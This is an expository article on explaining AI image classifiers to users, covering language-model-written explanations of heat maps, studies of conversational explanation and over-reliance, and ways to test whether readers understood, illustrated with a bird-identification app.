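To show the different questions people ask, Miller imagines a conversation about a program that labels an image "spider". The program says it chose spider over beetle because the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training images had that label. When asked why it didn't choose octopus, it replies that it classifies only arthropods. The first answer explains one decision, while the other two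 are about how people built the system and what they built it for.

Phillips and colleagues likewise distinguish explanations of an output from explanations of the process behind it. Paterakis and colleagues argue that most methods neglect the process. They want explanations to cover the data, the analysis set-up, the training, the output and the model's quality, and they offer a bank of 112 questions users might ask. They describe how engineers treat a ranking of influential variables as a sufficient explanation, while decision-makers want to know whether the data are trustworthy in all operating conditions.

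For the bird app, an account of the process would cover where the training photos came from, how many were dark, how the developer tested the app and who corrects mistakes. Most of this belongs on a separate page. The test results in poor light also belong in the explanation of this answer, because they affect how far the user can rely on it.

Public guidance takes a similarly broad view. Phillips and colleagues summarise guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute. The guidance asks organisations to be transparent and accountable, consider the context, and reflect on how their system affects individuals and society. It covers the reasons for a decision, the data, who is responsible, and the steps taken to make the system fair and safe. An explanation that starts from the technical record can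 easily leave out who is responsible, but a patient who doubts the result of a scan needs someone to contact as well as a list of concepts.

### Letting a language model write the account

An app that handles millions of photos needs its explanations written automatically. The safest way to use a language model for this is to give it the record and have it supply only the wording. In the exercise experiment, GPT-4 received the two exercises and the properties on which each was better. It added everyday knowledge, such as the fact that running is a cardio exercise. One of the researchers then checked the explanations for invented facts. Paterakis and colleagues propose language-model agents that would also run several explanation tools and adapt the results to each reader.

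It is riskier to show a vision-language model a heat map and ask what it means. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, tested this with Grad-CAM maps. Colours laid over a photo can hide the object, so they blacked out the unimportant parts instead. If $v$ is a pixel's importance from 0 to 1, their method multiplies its brightness by

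$$M = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(\beta - v)}}$$

With $\alpha = 25$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a pixel with an importance of 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness and one with 0.3 keeps 8%. The researchers read 200 outputs and judged whether each was acceptable. For GPT-4o-mini, 86% were acceptable with blacked-out images and 76% with coloured overlays. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 79% and 54%.

Even by the best of these figures, about one text in seven was wrong, and an acceptable text may still give the wrong reason. The language model receives the predicted label and has to relate it to whatever is visible. If the label is "song sparrow" and the chest is visible, it may write about a dark central spot, which song sparrows often have. But the vision model may have responded only to the colour of the chest, in which case the sentence would be fluent and correct about song sparrows but would give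 a reason the vision model didn't use.

Miller notes that when the goal is to win trust, a convincing explanation may serve the explainer better than one that is more likely to be true. A company that wants users to trust its app therefore has a motive to prefer the more convincing explanation.

A developer can check the text against the record as follows:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Match each claim to an entry in the record, or to a general fact that an expert has approved, and delete the rest.
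3. Check that the cause described as the main one makes the largest difference between the two answers.
4. Check that the text includes the second species and any known weakness that applies to the photo.
5. Change the record and generate the text again. If the reeds now make the largest difference and the text still puts the streaks first, the language model is ignoring the record.

If the heat map or the concept scores are unfaithful, these checks can't correct them, and a text that matches them perfectly will be unfaithful too.

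### Explanations as conversations

Miller describes explanation as a social transfer of knowledge that depends on what the explainer thinks the other person already believes. Unlike fixed text, a conversation can adapt to those beliefs. Phillips and colleagues knew of no such two-way explanation in 2021. People can now ask a language model about an explanation in their own words, and some systems run new explanation methods in reply. Experiments have mostly tested how well these systems answer questions, and much less whether they ask useful ones.

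Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, studied conversations about heat maps with 60 people from a range of academic disciplines, none of whom had worked on explainable AI research. Each person saw maps from one of four methods, including SHAP, which divides a model's output among parts of the image. A third discussed the maps with the question-answering model LLaVA-1.5, and another third with EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained on conversations it had generated itself. The rest spent 15 minutes rereading the material alone.

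Before and after, participants compared three image classifiers with accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. For each of five images, all three classifiers gave the same answer and only their heat maps differed. Participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Heat-map method | Reading alone | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
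|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36 → 32 | 36 → 44 | 36 → 52 |
| Grad-CAM | 80 → 84 | 76 → 84 | 80 → 92 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 → 24 | 24 → 28 | 20 → 44 |
| SHAP | 44 → 48 | 48 → 60 | 48 → 80 |
| Average | 45 → 47 | 46 → 54 | 46 → 67 |

The improvement with EMCEE is large, but each figure for a single method comes from only five people. The researchers also chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking maps. Participants may have learned to prefer sensible maps, which would mislead them whenever a poor model produces one. Their trust in the explanations also rose, but the study didn't test whether they could spot a wrong classification.

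The participants asked 358 questions. Of these, 168 were about the explanation they were shown, 87 were about basic ideas such as what a deep learning model is, and 103 went further, such as asking what would happen if part of the animal were hidden. Three annotators rated a sample of 30 replies from each system. They judged 80–87% of EMCEE's replies factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70–77% for LLaVA-1.5. The filter that removed false statements from EMCEE's training conversations was right only 79.5% of the time. It checked general facts about machine learning, but not whether a reply matched the explanation on the screen.

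Conversation helped people much less when they had to make decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some saw only the advice, while others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, two kinds of scripted chat, or a language-model agent that chose and ran the explanation tools.

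| Help | Agreed with the AI | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat that steered users | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model agent | 89% | 11% | 63% |

The differences in final accuracy weren't statistically significant. Every kind of explanation made people more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and the agent had the largest effect. People who used the agent also scored worst on an objective measure of how well they understood which features mattered. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. Their results fit that idea, but the experiment didn't isolate it as the cause.

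In a pilot study, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for a language-model assistant over good written help. The 42 participants got charts of how a model predicted bicycle rentals, along with either the assistant or a fixed set of questions and answers. The two groups did about equally well at understanding the model, finding its weaknesses and predicting rentals.

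These results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could learn to read an unfamiliar kind of picture, and their comparison group had nobody to ask. Kruschel and colleagues gave both groups answers to common questions. A bird app should probably start with a well-written page of answers and add a chat for questions the page doesn't cover.

### Pictures, demonstrations and analogies

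In Zhang's study, the type of picture mattered more than the conversation. Before any discussion, people chose the right classifier 76–80% of the time with Grad-CAM's broad highlights but only 20–24% with integrated gradients. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also found less over-reliance with highlights than with written explanations that were harder to take in. But a picture that is easy to read is not necessarily a reliable guide to mistakes, as the HIVE results for Grad-CAM showed.

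The evidence on interactive demonstrations is also mixed. The dashboard in the loan experiment let people change an applicant's details and see the new prediction, yet they still relied on the AI too much. In the experiment by Bogani and colleagues, editing concepts seemed to help some people identify sparrows. The results may differ because people could compare "striped chest" with the photo, whereas the loan applications offered nothing similar to check the AI's reasons against.

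None of these experiments tested analogies, so the case for them rests on intuition. An analogy can quickly give a newcomer a rough idea, but it also brings in details that don't apply. "The app compares your photo with a field guide" suggests that the app checks a list of markings and ignores the background. A writer who uses this analogy should add that the reeds can affect the answer, then ask readers whether the background matters, because a "no" would show that the analogy had misled them.

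### Testing whether readers understood

Kruschel and colleagues tested understanding with multiple-choice questions about the model's actual behaviour, rather than with ratings. They had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand for bicycles in strong wind. People who relied only on common sense would therefore get some answers wrong.

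The participants predicted bicycle rentals better than the model did, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with 121. But they correctly answered only about 48% of the questions about how the model worked and 33% of those about where it failed. Guessing would give 20% and 17%. People can make good decisions with a model they don't understand well, perhaps by relying on what they already know, so a test should measure both their decisions and their understanding.

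For the sparrow notice, a developer could ask:

- Which other species could this be?
- Out of ten dark photos with a score like this, how many would the app get wrong?
- If a better photo showed fine streaks, which species would fit better?
- Could anything besides the bird have affected the answer?

Readers can find the first two answers in the notice and work out the third from the contrast. If most readers answer no to the last question, the word "mainly" isn't enough, and the developer has to mention the reeds in the notice again. The developer should then show new readers a mix of right and wrong identifications, some with the notice and some with only the species name. This will test whether the notice helps readers reject the wrong identifications without rejecting more of the right ones.
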